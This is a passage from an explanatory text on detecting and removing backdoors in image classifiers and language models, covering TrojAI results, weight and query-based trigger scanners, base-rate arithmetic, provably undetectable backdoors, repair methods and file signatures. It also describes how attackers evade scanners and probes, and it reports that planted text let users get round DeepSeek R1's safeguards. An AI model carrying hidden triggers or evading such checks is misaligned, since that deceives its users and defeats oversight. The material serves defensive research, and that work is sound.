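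Several of the backdoors described earlier don't fit the method's assumption of one small, fixed trigger that works on every input. Checkerboard's pattern covers the whole picture, so its mask may be large. FLIP's stripes turn trucks into "deer" but may not affect ships, so the program would have to search every pair of classes. For a model with 43 kinds of road sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. An arrangement of objects, such as a person under an umbrella, isn't a fixed pattern. A backdoor that shrinks boxes has no target class to search for.

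### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. From 2020, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden collections of clean and tampered models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but works best when the model is small and there are reference models to compare it with. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

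The table shows AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for trigger reconstruction in some of the rounds. Where the report lists more than one team, the table gives the best and worst scores.

| Models tested | Date of round | Best AUROC | Worst AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
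| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | – |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | – |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ODSCAN had the best result on object-detection models. It first picks a few likely pairs of original and target classes, then searches for triggers around the objects. Across 594 models, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for methods adapted from image classification.

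The scores probably overstate how well the detectors would do elsewhere. Teams could tune their detectors on sample models from the same round, and several that did well in one image round did badly in another. Reese and colleagues also found the detectors very sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, for instance to the learning rate.

Some detectors also did worse on weaker backdoors, whose triggers work less often. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that often fails. In the language-model round, every trigger had to work at least 95% of the time. The organisers later tested the four best detectors, all of which had scored a perfect AUROC, on a small set of models with weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker triggers lowered the typical detector's AUROC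 by less than 0.05.

Detectors also flag clean models. A model may learn that cows stand on grass and then label almost anything on grass a cow. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans". Attackers can exploit these shortcuts too, so detecting one can be useful, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

### Scanners that read a language model's weights

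A program can improve a trial trigger in an image by changing pixels gradually, but it can't change words that way, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. *CSO-LLM* (2026) found that several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in only some set-ups, and fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Ordinary words can also look like triggers. For example, "terrible" pushes any model towards calling a review negative, so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) penalises words that already have a strong link to the suspected answer.

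Microsoft researchers avoided most of the search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. Tampered models often reproduce training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner collects phrases that recur in these outputs and scores each one by three signs:

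- The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, in the technical sense of the weights a language model uses to combine information from different tokens.
- The phrase makes the model's output more predictable.
- The phrase makes the model's usual reply much less likely.

It then tries the ten best candidates on ordinary prompts and raises an alarm if one of them changes the replies enough.

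The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, though one of the triggers it found looked nothing like the real one. The scanner often doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of a trigger can activate the backdoor. In one very small model, single tokens from a five-token trigger worked about half the time.

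An attacker could train the model to ignore these near misses. Triggers that are topics rather than fixed phrases may also escape detection. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 free outputs from a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise, and only one had anything to do with it. This tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner with simpler sampling, not the full program. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply. A false medical claim that the model words differently each time would be harder to find.

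Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The user needs the original model from which someone made the suspect one, plus about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The program subtracts the original weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token $v$. Ordinary fine-tuning also affects some tokens more than others, so it converts this raw score $s_v$ to

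$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score in the clean versions. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and "ledger" came first out of 49,152 tokens.

The method ranked a token from the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In a separate test of detection, it flagged none of six clean models. Khilar then attacked the method by adding its score to the training loss as a penalty. This hid the trigger in all eight models tested, and the backdoor still worked every time. The method is also little help in repairing a model. After Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

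### Searching with queries alone

A user without access to the weights can search for a trigger by trying words one by one. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this on about 800 language models that the researchers had tampered with, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the models wrongly labelled harmful requests "safe" when the trigger was present. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. This takes about 3.6 million answers per model.

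According to the paper, the search found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based methods, which need the model's weights, never found it and instead found other strings that made the model misbehave. But Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger in the candidate list, so when the trigger was a phrase, the test was easier than a real user's search would be. Trying every pair of the same tokens would mean testing 576 million candidates.

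Their blog post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports more mixed results. In one model the planted trigger ranked near the middle, because many other tokens also broke the model's safeguards. Hughes and colleagues think this general weakness is a useful warning sign, even if the user never finds the trigger. A more elaborate method that does use the weights found 42% of the triggers.

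They also argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants. A phrase such as "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, so a search for any unusual effect would turn up many harmless phrases. This is a serious limitation for misleading outputs, because a hospital could test for false advice about a particular drug but couldn't test every claim an attacker might have planted.

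A team from Purdue University won TrojAI's language-model rounds with BAIT, a method that searches for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Training a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also strengthens the links between the words of that sentence. If the sentence is "Michael! He is the best!", the model may complete it after seeing only the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of several ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words each time. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights.

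Reese and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT on 125 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models. They also tested ICLScan, which puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies it. Anyone using ICLScan has to know the planted behaviour in advance.

| Tampered models | Microsoft scanner (%) | BAIT (%) | ICLScan (%) |
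|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83.3 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 66.7 | 42.8 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 100 | 92.3 | 33.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83.3 | 76.9 | 41.6 |

The developers of the Microsoft scanner ran this comparison on models they had tampered with themselves, so it may favour their method. BAIT also misses some backdoors for a reason unrelated to tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to the length of the input and need no trigger phrase, and BAIT did not flag any of the backdoored models.

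### How often an alarm is right

Tampered models are probably rare, so a scanner's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones even if its error rate is low. Suppose attackers have tampered with 1 in every 1,000 models in a public collection, and a scanner catches 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are tampered with, and the scanner catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

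An alarm is more likely to be right if there was already reason to suspect the model. If the model came from a source where 1 in 10 files is bad, the same alarm would be right 68% of the time. If a second test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the 2% would rise to about 27%, provided the two tests made their mistakes on different models. Two trigger searches might not meet that condition, because the same natural trojan could cause a false alarm in both.

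The scanner could wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,000 clean models if half its alarms in the public collection were to be right. To show this, researchers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The Microsoft scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging but far too small a test. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13.

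### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. An efficient test is one that still finishes in a realistic time as the model grows. The result also rules out trigger reconstruction for these models, since finding a working trigger would reveal the backdoor.

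The proof for full access, as Khilar summarises it, covers two kinds of simple two-layer network. In both, the first layer normally consists of random numbers. The attacker instead draws the numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern, which later works as a secret key to the backdoor. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, a test would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Nobody has proved that such problems are hard, but much of modern cryptography relies on similar unproven assumptions. Later work extended the idea to standard image networks, and in one case to backdoors that even tests with unlimited computing power can't detect.

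The theorem doesn't cover every backdoor, and most of those in this section can plainly be detected. It also assumes an attacker who constructs the weights directly, such as a hired trainer. Someone who can only poison the data has to rely on the victim's training to produce the backdoor. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that this limits the attacker, because ordinary training can't pick up a secret pattern that is hard to learn. If Kaneko is right, undetectable backdoors are mainly a danger to people who accept finished models from others.

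### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues credit Goldwasser's work with evidence that this could be practical and avoid some of the difficulty of perfect detection. A simple case shows how it can work. Suppose the correct rule $f$ is linear, so that $f(x+r)=f(x)+f(r)$, and the tampered model $g$ follows it on 99% of all inputs. Instead of asking for $g(x)$, the user picks a random $r$ and computes

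$$g(x+r)-g(r)$$

If the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, $x+r$ is as random as $r$, so any trigger in $x$ disappears. Each of the two answers is wrong at most 1% of the time, so the result computed from them is wrong at most 2% of the time, whatever the trigger was. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result reduces the error further, but the user never learns whether there was a backdoor.

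Recognising a road sign isn't a linear rule, so practical methods have no such guarantee. One TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it forgets its task and the backdoor, then reteaches the task with a small set of correct labels. In a test on road-sign models, deleting some of the weights reduced attack success to 24% but left clean models only 51% accurate. A network that corrects the model's internal activity reduced attack success to 7% and kept clean models 98% accurate, but its developers had trained it on 288 similar models, half of them tampered with.

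Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a repaired model is clean. Some backdoors in language models have survived ordinary safety training, and training against misbehaviour sometimes made the model recognise its trigger more precisely.

### Checking a single output

A trigger usually overrides everything else in the input, so an output that hardly changes when the input does is suspicious. STRIP, an early test for image classifiers, blends the suspect picture with several others and measures the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

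$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

Given a blend of a stop sign and a dog, the model normally spreads its probability over several classes, so the entropy $H$ is high. If a sticker makes the model output "speed limit 50" for every blend, $H$ stays close to zero.

Dunnett and colleagues describe TRACE, a 2025 method for object detectors that changes the background and measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies. An ordinary sign might score 0.94, 0.81 and 0.88 against three backgrounds, while a sign with a trigger scores 0.97 each time. A very clear ordinary sign could score just as consistently, so the threshold for flagging an object has to allow for ones that are easy to recognize.

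These tests depend on the trigger surviving the change. In the clean-image attack on street scenes, the traffic and pedestrians act as the trigger, so a new background would remove them and the model's confidence would no longer stay steady. TRACE would also have nothing to measure if the backdoor made the object disappear. *MetaBackdoor* shows a similar gap in STRIP. When the trigger was an input length of at least 90 tokens, STRIP worked only if its altered copies were also that long.

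A user with access to the model's internal activity can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise when a backdoor activates. Reese and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.993 for the best probe on each backdoor. The AUROC averaged 0.998 when the planted reply came directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later. They trained the probes on examples containing the trigger, which a real user wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that exceeded 0.99 without such examples, but warns that an attacker could train a backdoor to evade a known probe.

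### Comparison with other models and other evidence

Another check is to give the same input to a second model. If the first has a backdoor and the second was trained independently, the second will probably give the right answer and the two will disagree. But two models without backdoors that are each 95% accurate can also disagree on up to 10% of ordinary inputs, so a user needs some way to settle the disagreements.

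Agreement between models is weak evidence if they share training data. Two developers who train on the same poisoned public collection can end up with the same backdoor, and their models will agree on the wrong answer. The same can happen if both models started from the same tampered base model or were trained on the outputs of the same teacher model. Even clean models may share a weakness, which is why an adversarial example designed on one often fools another. A buyer should therefore ask where each model's data and starting weights came from, even if the models come from different companies.

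A user with no second model to compare against can make one by distillation. One of TrojAI's more successful methods for users with little data was to train several students on a suspect model's outputs and look for differences between the teacher and the students. An ordinary backdoor gets lost in distillation, so a backdoored teacher should differ from its students. The method could fail if the labels are designed to carry the backdoor into the student, as in softFLIP.

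Evidence from outside the model is harder for the same attacker to falsify. A radar that measured distance directly would often reveal the errors of about 5 metres that ShrinkBox caused, but the cheap systems that ShrinkBox targets use a camera to avoid buying other sensors. A speed limit can be checked against a map, and a medical answer against the knowledge graph described earlier, but the map or graph may itself be out of date or false.

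### Checksums, signatures and records

The hash mentioned earlier, also called a checksum, shows whether a model file matches the official release. If the file and its checksum are on the same web page, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key but can't forge one without the secret key.

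Datasets can carry signatures too. This is especially useful when a dataset is a list of web addresses, because whoever controls an address can replace the picture after the dataset's creators have checked it. A stored checksum for each picture would reveal the change.

Both methods can prove that a file is unchanged, but not that it was clean to begin with. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that ended up in DeepSeek R1's training data. The text reportedly let users get around the model's safeguards. If their account is right, the official file would still have matched its checksum. Their account also conflicts with Semgrep's earlier statement that there is no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in a widely used open model.

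As Microsoft explains, malware scanners can find harmful code hidden in a model file but not a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is only a set of numbers, like the rest of the model.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of which data a developer used and where each part came from. Such records alone can't identify a poisoned example, but if someone later discovers that a source was bad, the developer can find the models trained on it and retrain them without it. Users who downloaded only the finished weights would have to rely on the developer to tell them whether their model was affected.
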